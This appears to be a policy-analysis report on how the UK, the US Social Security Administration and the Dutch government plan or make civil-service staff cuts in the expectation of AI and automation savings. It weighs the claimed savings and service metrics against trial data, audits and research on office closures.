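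The £45bn figure is ambitious compared with the time savings in the Copilot trials. Britain spent £260bn on public sector staff in 2024-25. If every public employee, including nurses, teachers and police officers, saved the 26 minutes a day that Copilot users reported, and employers converted all of that time into budget savings, the total would be about £15bn, a third of the £45bn. The other £30bn would have to come from less fraud, cheaper systems or much larger time savings.

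Larger savings are quite possible, because AI tools have improved a great deal since departments tested Copilot in late 2024 and more staff now use them. The think tank Re:State surveyed 1,747 civil servants for its 2026 study of how Whitehall works and found that 82% used AI in their work, up from 30% a year earlier (Pickles, 2026, *The Re:View 30 October 2026*). But much of the £45bn would not be cash even if it were achieved in full, because a doctor who sees 13% more patients, for example, costs the hospital as much as before.

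### The efficiency plans in the 2025 Spending Review

In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for the following years, departments agreed to plans for almost £14bn a year of efficiencies by 2028-29. All 17 main departments expected some of the gains to come from their workforces. Most hoped to achieve this with digital and AI tools, fewer consultants and more sharing of services such as human resources. Many also planned to pay staff to leave.

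The published plans do not explain how departments calculated their expected savings on staff. The National Audit Office sees a risk that they used different methods. It also sees a risk that departments are missing larger savings because they have not thought through how AI could change whole jobs.

Paul Johnson, then head of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), was blunter and suggested that the Treasury was "making up numbers", according to City AM's *Spending Review*. City AM also pointed out that health and defence were due to find billions in efficiencies while their budgets rose in real terms. The Treasury's definition allows both, since a hospital that treats more patients with a larger budget may still be more efficient. This means that a good part of the £14bn was never going to return to the Treasury.

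Some projections for later years also depend on funding that the government has not yet committed. In *10 Year Efficiency Projections*, some departments assumed investment in years for which the government had not yet set budgets. They counted the gains from the full investment because they intended to prioritise it at the next review.

### Administration budgets and 40,000 jobs

The government made a firmer commitment to cut administration budgets, which pay for departments' running costs other than frontline services. These budgets must fall by at least 11% in real terms by 2028-29 and 16% by 2029-30, according to the National Audit Office. The stated aim is to move money from central government to the services people use.

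A 16% budget cut means a larger cut in staff, because pay is likely to rise faster than prices. The IFS used a forecast that public sector pay would grow by 0.5% a year in real terms, which makes each employee 2% to 2.5% more expensive over four or five years. A budget that falls from £100 to £84 will then pay for only about 82 people for every 100 it paid for before, so the IFS put the fall in administrative headcount at 18%. The Institute for Government estimated that departments might have to cut around 40,000 jobs, or about 8% of the whole civil service (Markson, 2026, *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*).

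For 82 people to do the work of 100, each would have to save about 80 minutes in a 7.5-hour day and spend all of it on the work of colleagues who had left. That saving is three times what Copilot users reported. The trials are a fair test of this target because they mostly involved the kind of office staff that administration budgets pay for.

Departments can close part of the gap without AI by merging their finance and personnel teams, hiring fewer consultants or dropping some of their work. The Treasury's second most senior official told MPs in February 2026 that AI could help it give equally good advice with a "slightly smaller" workforce. That is closer to what the trials support than an 18% cut is.

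### Paying people to leave

The Institute for Government approved of the government's decision to cut budgets and let those cuts determine civil service headcount. Earlier governments had set headcount targets and missed them, and the institute thinks such targets distort decisions about whom to employ. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, mentioned about 10,000 job losses when questioned, but did not make this a target.

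A budget limit takes effect whether or not an office has found a way to do its work with fewer people, as one did at HMRC in 2014. The 2025 plan offers protection because its cuts fall on administration and phase in over several years, which gives departments time to test new tools first.

Cutting staff also costs money. More than 8,500 civil servants are expected to leave under existing schemes by March 2027, at a cost of £536m, or about £63,000 each. At that rate, 40,000 departures would cost £2.5bn. The government set aside £150m for exit schemes in the Spending Review, according to the Institute for Government. Departments can reduce the bill by not replacing people who retire or resign, but they cannot then choose which posts fall vacant.

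Departments may also choose poorly when they use exit schemes. In the Re:State survey, among people whose department had run a voluntary scheme, four times as many thought the leavers were high performers as thought they were poor ones. These are colleagues' impressions, but they are plausible because good staff can find other jobs more easily. Canada's government lost experienced pay advisors early, in much the same way.

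So far the cuts have been concentrated in a few places. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, lost 800 full-time equivalent staff, or 13% of its total, in the last quarter of 2025 (Markson, 2026, *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter*). The Ministry of Defence and the environment department also shrank over the year, but HMRC gained 4,570 people and DWP gained 1,385. At the end of 2025 the civil service employed 555,000 people, counting each part-timer as one person, which was more than at any time since 2006.

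### The £16 billion reported for 2025-26

HM Treasury published its first results on 21 October 2026 in *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance*. Departments reported £16bn of gains in 2025-26, or 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, about double the 2% target. Only £9.2bn of this was efficiency. The other £7.2bn was what the Treasury calls savings, meaning planned spending that did not happen because of lower demand, a change of policy or a cancelled project.

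Health accounted for £10.3bn, or 63% of the total, and 69% of the efficiencies. Some of the departments that reported the largest gains relative to their budgets had hardly become more efficient. The housing and local government department reported gains worth 15.7% of its budget, but £588m of the £595m came from savings rather than efficiencies. Savings also made up seven eighths of the environment department's gains, which were worth 9.4% of its budget.

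| How departments made their efficiencies | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning policies and services | £2,590m | 28.2% |
| Other, mostly NHS gains with no breakdown | £2,398m | 26.1% |
| Staffing and organisation | £1,934m | 21.0% |
| Better purchasing and contracts | £1,364m | 14.8% |
| Buildings | £539m | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | £366m | 4.0% |

The £366m for technology is less than 1% of the £45bn that digitisation is meant to be worth each year. The £366m probably understates technology's contribution, because departments could record savings from a new online process under service redesign, and savings from a post that software made unnecessary under staffing. The NHS, where AI note-taking may be having some effect, mostly did not break down its gains by category.

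The figure also includes changes that save no staff time. HMRC saved about £26m by retiring old systems and using cheaper software licences and hosting. None of the four examples the Treasury gave of departmental efficiencies involved AI. The nearest was at DWP, which saved around £24m by improving its online services so that fewer people phoned. This is a real gain if callers found what they needed online and did not give up.

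Departments supplied all the figures. The Treasury checked them with departments' finance teams, but the National Audit Office did not audit them. Each department set its own baseline, an estimate of what it would have spent without the change. A higher baseline produces a larger reported gain, and outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. Auditors had doubts about most of the gains departments reported after the Gershon review.

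In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026), the Institute for Government asks the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did. The Treasury has no plans to repeat the release. From 2026-27, large departments will report their own results in their annual reports, so anyone who wants a national total will have to add them up.

### New targets on top of the old ones

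In its November 2025 Budget, before these results were available, the government added £2.8bn of efficiencies and savings for 2028-29. Treasury minister Murray (2025) told an MP in *Government Departments* that this was 0.5% of day-to-day budgets. Murray did not provide the breakdown by department that the MP had asked for, but promised that the NHS would reinvest its part in patient care.

The extra target let the government lower its spending plans. Day-to-day spending was due to grow by about 0.5% a year in real terms in 2028-29 and 2029-30, instead of 1%, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *autumn budget 2025* (2025). The government counted this saving several years before anybody could know whether departments would achieve it. If they do not, it will have to find more money or accept a worse service.

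By October 2026 the IFS was urging ministers to concentrate on delivering the existing plans (Harvey-Rich, 2026, *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*). Helen Miller, the institute's director, warned that a Budget assuming cuts the chancellor did not intend to make would be "a work of fiction" (quoted in Kaye, 2026, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*).

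Before becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham said that the civil service must become "smaller and more strategic", according to Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026). His plan also gives local areas more control over tax and funding. If local bodies take over work from Whitehall, the civil service will shrink, but those bodies will still have to pay people to do the work.

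John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, announced further plans for the civil service in the Budget of 28 October. The Institute for Government called the plans ambitious in *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026), but said the government still had to back them up. Pickles, who runs Re:State, was disappointed by the lack of substantive action in the Budget as a whole.

The public finances leave little room for the plans to fail. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government has a margin of £15bn in 2029-30 under one of its fiscal rules. The efficiencies from the 2025 Spending Review are worth almost as much each year. If departments achieved none of them and the Treasury made up the difference, nearly the whole margin would go. Even a partial failure would put pressure on ministers to cut services instead. The government will revisit the efficiencies in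 a new spending review in 2027.

### The unions' demands

The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which has about 170,000 members in the civil service, was preparing a strike ballot in October 2026. It wanted a 10% pay rise, a guarantee against compulsory redundancies and an end to what it called "damaging job-cut programmes". It also asked for progress towards a four-day week, which would openly give staff part of any time AI saves.

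The union's strongest argument, which the Copilot trials support, is that the government is planning for fewer staff based on savings it has not yet demonstrated. The trials also suggest that staff would be more reluctant to report time savings if they expected to lose their jobs as a result, and some DWP users worried about this.

A ban on compulsory redundancies would be hard to combine with the 16% budget cut. The Institute for Government doubts that voluntary schemes alone can deliver the cut. Departments would then depend on ordinary turnover, which may leave too many people in some teams and too few in others. If budgets still fell by 16%, a higher pay rise of 10% in real terms would increase the required cut in administrative headcount from 18% to about 24%.

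### The auditors' advice on planning for fewer staff

In its July 2026 advice on workforce planning, the National Audit Office said that when organisations free up staff time, they should decide whether to cut posts, improve the service or serve more people.

The auditors also list obstacles to cutting posts or handling more cases. Contracts may fix staff hours, and managers may worry about the strain of a faster pace. The auditors therefore want departments to base their plans on evidence about productivity and to test several scenarios.

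The prison and probation service underestimated the staff it needed to manage offenders' sentences by about 34%, or 5,400 full-time equivalent posts, because it relied on poor assumptions about how long each activity takes. It has since catalogued the timings in detail. A department that estimates its AI savings by multiplying 26 minutes by its number of employees is making the same kind of assumption.

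The advice is compatible with using AI and with smaller workforces. The auditors think AI could bring very substantial gains, and in June 2026 the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, told MPs that departments' workforce plans did not yet reflect the change well enough. But National Audit Office staff warn that people may rely too heavily on automated systems, and that new recruits will learn less on the job if software does the simple tasks. An office could then save money for several years before it ran short of people able to spot the software's mistakes.

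The auditors recommend that the Treasury expand its efficiency framework to explain how departments should estimate staff savings from digital technology and report what they achieve. This would make it easier to compare departments' claims. The recommendation does not cover errors that reach the public.

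## Staff cuts and AI phone agents at US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) lost 13% of its staff in one year, whereas Britain plans to shrink its administrative workforce over several. The SSA then moved many of its remaining employees to its phone lines, where software was answering more of the calls. Phone waits have since fallen considerably, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the software and whether other work suffered.

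### Who depends on SSA

SSA pays pensions to retired workers, and benefits to disabled people and the families of workers who have died. This year 75 million people will receive over $1.6 trillion, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). In a survey cited in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, more than a third of recipients said they could not afford necessities such as food or housing without the money.

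Disabled people can claim benefits under two programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) requires a work history, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) requires low income and few assets. People apply online, by phone or at one of about 1,230 field offices, where staff help them list their treatments, medical tests and past jobs. A state agency then decides whether they are disabled enough to qualify. People it refuses can appeal, eventually to a judge who works for SSA.

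### The loss of 7,500 staff

SSA announced early in 2025 that it would cut 7,000 jobs. At the time, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit set up by President Trump and led by Elon Musk, was running a government-wide drive to cut federal spending. SSA called its workforce "bloated" and said it had found over $800m in savings for the year, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security Administration Faces Turmoil After 8,000+ Staff Cuts and Reporting Changes*. SSA made the cuts mostly through retirements, resignations and payments to people who agreed to leave.

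The Social Security Administration (SSA) had 57,384 employees in January 2025 and 49,880 a year later. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the cuts, quotes these government figures in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Staffing has since fallen more slowly, to 49,683 in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). SSA had not been so small since 1967, before Supplemental Security Income existed.

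More than half of those who left SSA were specialists who help people apply for benefits, staff who deal with visitors and callers, or IT workers, so the cuts did not fall mainly on work that software could take over. SSA would have needed the IT workers to automate anything.

SSA's payroll request for the following year was about $7.7bn, or roughly $150,000 per employee, so 7,500 fewer staff would save about $1.1bn a year. The same budget proposal asked Congress for $600m for technology. Frank Bisignano became commissioner in May 2025 and presented his plans to automate more of the work that June, after thousands of employees had left. The staff cuts came before anyone had shown that automation could replace those people. SSA seems to have started from a staffing target, whereas Canada's government had a forecast of what its pay software would save.

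### The phone agent

In August 2024, before the staff cuts, SSA moved its national 800 number to a new platform that can hold more calls in a queue and answer some of them automatically. Its voice chatbot can answer 74 frequently asked questions, according to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by SSA's Office of the Inspector General. Callers can also use automated menus to check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.

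Biden administration officials had tested a chatbot but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, told KFF Health News that they wanted to clean up the policy information it relied on first. John McGing, a former SSA employee, reached the released version when he called to ask how his disabled son could avoid being overpaid. It gave him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. A bot with 74 answers may help someone asking about an office's opening hours, but people with complicated benefits often have questions that those answers don't cover.

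The inspector general reported that software handled 35 million of the 94 million calls to the 800 number in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The 35 million is probably an overcount, because until April 2025 SSA counted each automated response instead of each call, so one call about two things could count twice. SSA's figures work out to 3.5 million automated calls a month before the correction and about 2 million a month after. The total number of calls also fell, but by much less.

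SSA says that software handled 40% of calls in fiscal 2026. In the first seven months of that year, software served 13.2 million callers, which was 37% of all callers served but only 27% of incoming calls. SSA's count combines the chatbot with ordinary phone menus, so the chatbot's own share is unknown.

SSA does not offer its post-call survey to callers who deal only with software, so it knows little about whether they got what they needed. Among people who spoke to an employee and answered the survey, 87% said SSA had resolved their issue on first contact.

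### Moving staff to the phones

By June 2025 the number of employees available to answer the 800 number had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. In July SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day. The average wait, as SSA measures it, fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

The extra staff were probably the main reason for that drop, but they do not explain all of the year's changes in waiting times. Waits peaked at 30 minutes in January, before the staff cuts, when a new law changing the benefits of more than three million people brought a surge of calls. They fell to 12 minutes by May even though the phone lines were losing staff.

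According to press reports collected by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, SSA reassigned another 500 field-office employees in December 2025, and in January 2026 it reassigned 800 employees who processed claims and other requests. Others from digital services and disability work followed. Many of those reassigned had never dealt with the public, and they received only a few hours of training. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Bisignano defended the moves as "putting people where the work is", according to the Office of Rep. Larson.

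An employee who spends the day on the 800 number cannot see visitors or process claims. SSA's managers told the inspector general that they had not seen major problems at field offices as a result, but the auditors did not check this. Staff at some offices said waits for other services were growing, according to WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security’s phone wait times are putting a strain*.

### The agency's case

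The Social Security Administration (SSA) says that fiscal 2026 was the best year in its history. The table compares the first seven months (October to April) of three fiscal years, using figures the agency sent to Congress.

| October to April | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the 800 number | 48.2m | 58.8m | 48.3m |
| Callers served by staff | 16.3m | 17.5m | 22.9m |
| Callers served by software | 6.7m | 24.7m (overcounted) | 13.2m |
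| Average speed of answer | 34 min | 20 min | 8 min |
| Field-office callers served by staff | 14.7m | 15.3m | 11.8m |
| Field-office callers served by software | 0 | 1.4m | 5.7m |
| Field-office visits | 18.6m | 17.7m | 16.9m |
| Average wait at a field office | 30 min | 23 min | 21 min |
| Time to decide a disability claim | 230 days | 232 days | 195 days |

SSA served far more callers in 2025-26 than two years earlier, although it received about the same number of calls. On the 800 number, staff accounted for slightly more than half of the increase. At field offices, however, staff served 2.9 million fewer callers while software handled 5.7 million. Across both lines, software accounts for about three quarters of the growth in callers served.

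People also completed 37% more online transactions, partly because SSA ended 29 hours a week of scheduled website downtime. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's results, reports that productivity rose by 10% in fiscal 2025 and 8% in fiscal 2026. The inspector general agreed that phone service had improved in 2025 and credited the new platform and the reassigned staff.

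Visitors also waited less at field offices. Much of the drop probably comes from the rise in appointments from 1 million to 5.6 million, because visitors with appointments wait only about six minutes. Waiting times at the office don't include the wait for the appointment itself. In August 2025 more than half of retirees and bereaved relatives waited over a month for an appointment to claim benefits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In April 2026 Bisignano ended the policy of steering visitors towards appointments, which he said had turned people away.

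### How SSA counts a wait

SSA's main measure, the average speed of answer, covers only time on hold. When the expected wait is more than five minutes, callers can hang up and have SSA call them back. Those who accept the first offer count as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. In fiscal 2025 SSA called back 23.8 million people, and only 9.3 million reached an employee by staying on the line.

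According to the inspector general, the average speed of answer in September 2025 was 7 minutes, while callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes. These figures imply that about 37% of callers stayed on hold and 63% took a callback, which came after 62 minutes on average.

| | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA's average speed of answer | 13 min | 7 min |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 min | 19 min |
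| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 62 min |
| Estimated average for everyone who reached staff | 95 min | 46 min |

SSA's measure made the wait look about seven times shorter than it was, but waits did improve, since both averages roughly halved. The agency can fairly say that waiting for a callback is better than sitting on hold, but it did not tell callers how long the callback would take. It also cancelled any callbacks it had not made by the end of the day, so those people had to call again.

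About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025, more than a quarter of the total, ended without any service. In most of them the caller gave up or missed a callback, and about 3 million calls got a busy message. The average wait time excludes the time these callers spent waiting. Some people called more than once, so fewer than 25 million people were affected. The problem has since eased, but about 12 million calls in the seven months to April 2026 still ended without staff or software serving the caller.

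The inspector general concluded that SSA's published phone figures were accurate, meaning that SSA had calculated them correctly by its own definitions. SSA presented this as proof of better service in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Both its definitions and its choice of starting point were disputed. In *Statement for the Record* (Bisignano, 2026), the commissioner told Congress that waits had fallen 89%, from 42 minutes to under 5. Government Executive (2026) pointed out that the 42 minutes came from the worst month, November 2023. By September 2024, before the staff cuts, the average was already down to 12 minutes. The yearly averages, a fairer comparison, fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15 in 2025 and 5.6 in 2026.

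SSA says the average phone wait was down to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. Either most callers now get straight through, or most of those who would have to wait accept a callback. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because SSA stopped publishing callback waits in 2025. Bisignano told House members that wait figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

The agency's claims about the public's time are the least convincing. In August 2026 it said its improvements had saved people nearly 50 million hours, and in October it said they had saved 200 million in fiscal 2025 alone. The drop in average hold time that year, multiplied by the 33 million callers who reached staff, comes to about 7 million hours. Field-office visitors saved perhaps 3 million more. Nearly all of the 200 million would have to come from people who no longer needed to call or visit.

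### Disability claims and other backlogs

The number of people waiting for SSA's first decision on a disability claim fell from 1.26 million in June 2024 to about 853,000 in April 2026. Nearly two thirds of the drop came before Bisignano took office in May 2025, so the later changes cannot explain most of it.

The backlog has since started to grow again. SSA reported 862,000 pending claims for May 2026, 884,000 for July and 911,000 in its full-year results. In June it had expected to end the fiscal year at 815,000. The state agencies that decide these claims have also been losing staff. They had about 12,200 full-time equivalent posts in fiscal 2026, down from 13,400 two years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service.

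SSA has done less well on appeals. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that the number of people waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. SSA lost 13% of its judges over roughly the same period. People who got a decision had waited 266 days on average, down from 357 two years earlier, but that average covers only finished cases, so it can fall while the backlog grows. Faster first decisions also send refused applicants to the judges sooner.

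The critics' predictions did not come true at the processing centres, which correct payments and handle complicated claims. The centres lost about a fifth of their staff between fiscal 2024 and 2026, though reorganisations make the comparison rough. Their backlog rose to 6.2 million items in April 2025 but fell to 4.9 million a year later, even as SSA was moving some of their employees to the phones. SSA attributes the fall to better processes and automation. Field offices had a separate backlog of over 12 million unfinished transactions in December 2025, according to Washington Post reporting cited by the think tank.

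SSA may find it hard to keep this up. It hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, and a new claims specialist takes about two years to train. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some staff had considered leaving for jobs with more remote work. In *Federal Telework* (2026), GAO said that SSA needs a plan to keep a workforce with the right skills. SSA reportedly planned to hire 1,000 people in 2026, most of them to serve customers.

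### Wrong payments and stopped payments

SSA was already making many payment errors before the cuts. It got about 27,000 of 71,000 urgent payments wrong in fiscal 2023, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026). An earlier audit, reported by NECN, linked the processing centres' backlog to about $1.1bn in wrong payments. In a sample of those cases, SSA took an average of 698 days to deal with each one. Both audits cover periods before 2025, so they cannot show whether the cuts led to more errors.

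The evidence since then consists mostly of individual cases. In April 2025 SSA introduced software that flagged suspicious changes to bank details, and people whose changes were flagged had to prove their identity in person. One woman's payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number, KFF Health News reported. She borrowed money from her family, and travelled half an hour to an office to fix the problem. SSA estimated that the checks would affect 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2bn, mostly in staff time. That is about a year's pay for the 7,500 employees it had lost.

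SSA has also added 17 million missing dates of death to its records. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean it had recorded 17,000 living people as dead, and their payments could stop. In December 2025 it wrongly declared Helen Cvik, aged 94, dead, which left her with a $5,000 bill for her care and insurance, according to a television report quoted by Social Security News (2026). SSA had made the same mistake about her in 2017 and 2020, so her case is weak evidence about the effects of the cuts.

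### What happens when a field office closes

Wrong payments affect existing beneficiaries, while people who give up before applying leave no record. In July 2026, Democratic senators demanded an explanation of field-office closures (Wagner, 2026, *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow*). Earlier closures provide the best evidence of who gives up.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied 118 offices that SSA closed from 2000 onwards. SSA tended to close offices in places with fewer people and fewer applications, so comparing those places with the rest of the country could mislead. The paper instead compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The order of the closures looked random, and applications in the two groups had moved in parallel for three years beforehand.

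After a closure, disability applications from the area fell by 10%, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. Both were still down two years later. Each area lost about 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, so roughly eight in ten of the people deterred from applying would have qualified, compared with about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas.

Deshpande and Li also sorted applicants by how SSA had judged their cases.

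| What happened to people like this who applied | Fall in applications after a closure |
|---|---|
| Refused at every stage | 5% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, condition might improve | 17% |
| Approved at first, condition not expected to improve | 3% |

The most severely disabled people mostly still applied. Applications fell most among people whose cases were good but hard to prove, who probably gained most from help with the paperwork. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. As in Indiana's switch to call centres, people with the fewest resources lost most.

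Longer journeys explained only 4% of the fall in applications after offices closed. Crowding at the remaining offices, where average waits rose by about five minutes, explained 54%, and other costs of switching offices explained the rest. Applications also fell in the areas around the remaining offices, even though those areas had kept their own office. SSA usually let staff from a closed office move to another one, so the closures did not involve large job cuts.

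Using SSA's standard of who deserves benefits, Deshpande and Li estimated that the closures cost society $5.40 for every $1 they saved. But if only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closures were worth making.

The study does not show that the 2025 cuts had the same effect. SSI applicants could not apply online during the period it covers, and SSA's figures show that office waits have since become shorter. But field-office staff now serve 20% fewer callers, and most contact with local offices was by phone in the years Deshpande and Li studied. If people who needed that help have stopped applying, pending claims would fall and SSA would decide the remaining ones sooner, which would look like better service. SSA's table for Congress gives the number of pending disability claims but not the number of new ones.

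## The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 posts with AI

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch cabinet announced that it wants to cut about 25,000 full-time equivalent posts from central government by 2035. News reports described an AI-led overhaul, but the cabinet has not said how many of those posts it expects AI to replace. The plan gives offices nine years to adjust, far longer than the US Social Security Administration had. But the cabinet is counting on savings from 2027, and it will not present its goals for AI until the first quarter of that year.

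### What the cabinet announced

Eric van der Burg, the state secretary (deputy minister) in charge of making government more effective, set out the plan in a letter to parliament. The Dutch government's *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026) promises a simpler, smarter and smaller state, and a longer-term plan for the civil service within six months. The cabinet had set up a task force in June to move from analysis to action, according to the government's *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026).

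The central government had 160,016 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026), which reports the letter's main figures. They work in ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy. Removing 25,000 posts would cut staffing by 15.6%. But staffing had grown by about 46,500, or 41%, since 2018, so the government would still have about 19% more staff in 2035 than in 2018.

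Annual savings are due to rise from €901m in 2027 to €3.49bn in 2035. That is almost €140,000 for each post removed, probably more than the average civil servant costs, so some of the money will have to come from elsewhere. The cabinet plans to pool purchasing, standardise IT, use less office space and close some advisory bodies. It also expects technology to reduce its use of outside contractors, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). The Dutch government pointed out to MPs in May that ministries may save money while their staff count rises if they replace contractors with their own employees.

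The cabinet has exempted defence, the police and the courts because Van der Burg regards security as the state's core task. The tax authority and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, are unlikely to be spared, although both are already under strain (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*). Much of the target falls on agencies like these (Van Trigt, 2026, *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*).

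The cuts would vary widely by organisation. One could lose 60% of its staff, some about 45%, and many around 20%. The largest reductions are partly due to temporary budgets running out. The letter warns that the changes may affect the continuity of services, and says organisations must keep enough staff if they speed up departures.

### How much of the cut depends on AI

A government review assumes that offices can become more efficient by at most 0.5% a year. Over ten years that is about 5% of staff, or 8,000 posts, which the review estimates would provide about a third of the savings. This includes every kind of efficiency, so AI's share would be smaller. For the rest, the government has to change or stop some of its work. Van der Burg admitted this, and expects large gains from simpler policies with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren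 met 25.000 dalen* (2026).

Parliament has been more optimistic about AI. It has passed several non-binding motions asking the cabinet to raise productivity by 20% with AI, and Van der Burg cited them as a reason for the cuts. With a 20% rise, 83 people could do the work of 100, so the government could remove almost 17% of its posts without doing less. That is close to the planned cut but about four times the gain the review assumes.

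The review's limit may be too cautious, since AI tools are improving quickly and the plan runs to 2035. But it was based on experience with earlier Dutch digitisation and automation projects, which reduced staff and costs less than expected because new responsibilities, extra capacity needs and contractors absorbed some of the gains. The cabinet also wants to rely on Dutch and European suppliers where possible, which may leave its offices with weaker tools because few of the most advanced AI models come from Europe.

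### Cuts booked before the plans

The cabinet inherited some of the savings from its predecessor, which had ordered cuts of €1bn a year from 2029. The Dutch government (2025) described that target as purely budgetary, and it also told MPs that it had not used staff numbers to manage it. The current coalition then added a target that reaches €1.4bn a year from 2030, and the government acknowledged in May 2026 that the resulting choices might affect services. In September the cabinet asked for further savings, including €200m in 2028 from simpler rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil extra bezuinigen door regels te versimpelen* (2026).

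| Date | Savings | Plans for achieving them |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The previous cabinet's cuts begin | Ministries decide how to meet them |
| May 2026 | New target of €1.4bn a year from 2030 | None yet for AI |
| October 2026 | Total target of €3.49bn a year by 2035 | Estimate of 25,000 posts, with no figure for AI |
| Early 2027 | €901m due over the year | AI goals due by the end of March, civil service plan by late April |
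| 2035 | €3.49bn a year | |

Ministries' budgets already include the new cuts. The Dutch government's supplementary budget for the interior ministry cuts €2.4m for efficiency in 2027, rising to €14.9m in 2030. It cuts another €47.8m in 2030 for "renewal" of the civil service, but the cabinet has yet to publish the plan that will explain what this involves. The government has counted these savings before achieving them, as Canada did when it cut pay advisors' jobs before its software worked.

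Van der Burg told Van Trigt that the government has to invest first and save later. His timetable only partly allows this, because about a quarter of the final saving is due in 2027. Ministries could still test new tools before they lose the other three quarters. The previous cabinet's cuts probably account for much of the 2027 saving.

### Critics of starting with a number

Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, criticises the order of the cabinet's plan. In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026), he argues that the cabinet should first ask each department which staff it has added in the past six years, why, and what they have achieved. Parliament could then debate which of them the country still needs. Tom Lash, a journalist who covers government, similarly said in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar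 met 25 duizend dalen* (2026) that the cabinet was removing money first and looking for efficiency afterwards.

The case for starting with a number is that nothing else has worked, since the civil service grew while successive cabinets promised to shrink it. The newspaper de Volkskrant, quoted in Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, blames ministries' reluctance to cut themselves and MPs who ask ministers to do more more often than they ask them to do less. But the previous cabinet's target was also a sum of money, and staffing still rose by 2% in 2025, the first year of those cuts. That figure came too early to judge the target, because ministries were still deciding how to meet it.

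Parliament debated the plan on 3 November. Mohammed Mohandis of PRO, a left-wing opposition party, compared the letter to an empty shell, according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026). Arend Kisteman, of Van der Burg's own party, said that this time there was a hard target. André Flach of the SGP, a small Christian party, replied that naming a number had not yet achieved anything. Several MPs feared cuts to frontline services. Renilde Huizenga of D66, the prime minister's party, was less worried and argued that simpler procedures could leave staff more time to treat people as individuals. That would work only if agencies kept the staff whose time they freed.

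MPs returned to the subject in early December. Most wanted a more efficient government, but several said they did not know what the cabinet meant by an effective one, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). Mohandis asked what the government would stop doing. He and Stephan van Baarle of DENK, another opposition party, supported using AI to reduce civil servants' workload, as long as the public could still reach a person. Van der Burg said his main task was to save the €3.5bn.

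### The tax authority's programme of 2015

Van der Burg gives tax returns as an example, saying AI could check them so that the government needs fewer people to do it. The Dutch tax authority tried something similar in 2015. Eric Wiebes, then the state secretary for finance, launched an investment programme that used data analysis to identify the returns and debts that needed attention. The authority expected to cut about 5,000 existing jobs and create about 1,500 new ones, many for data specialists.

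In 2016 the authority offered staff across the organisation money to leave, whether or not it could do without them. The offer was very popular with older employees. About 5,000 people signed up, at a cost of around €700m, or roughly €140,000 each. Some of those who left had skills the authority still needed, and it had trouble recruiting replacements.

In January 2017 an independent committee led by Hans Borstlap and Tjibbe Joustra reported that the authority's leaders had bypassed normal decision-making and that the finance ministry had lacked proper control over the scheme. The head of the tax authority, Hans Leijtens, resigned. In 2018 Wiebes's successor replaced the programme with a more gradual one.

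The programme's idea was reasonable because software can compare millions of returns with other records far faster than inspectors can. The mistake was paying staff to leave before the new methods could take over their work. The 2026 letter requires organisations to keep enough staff when departures speed up, which would help prevent a repeat, but the target gives managers a reason to accept anyone who volunteers to leave.

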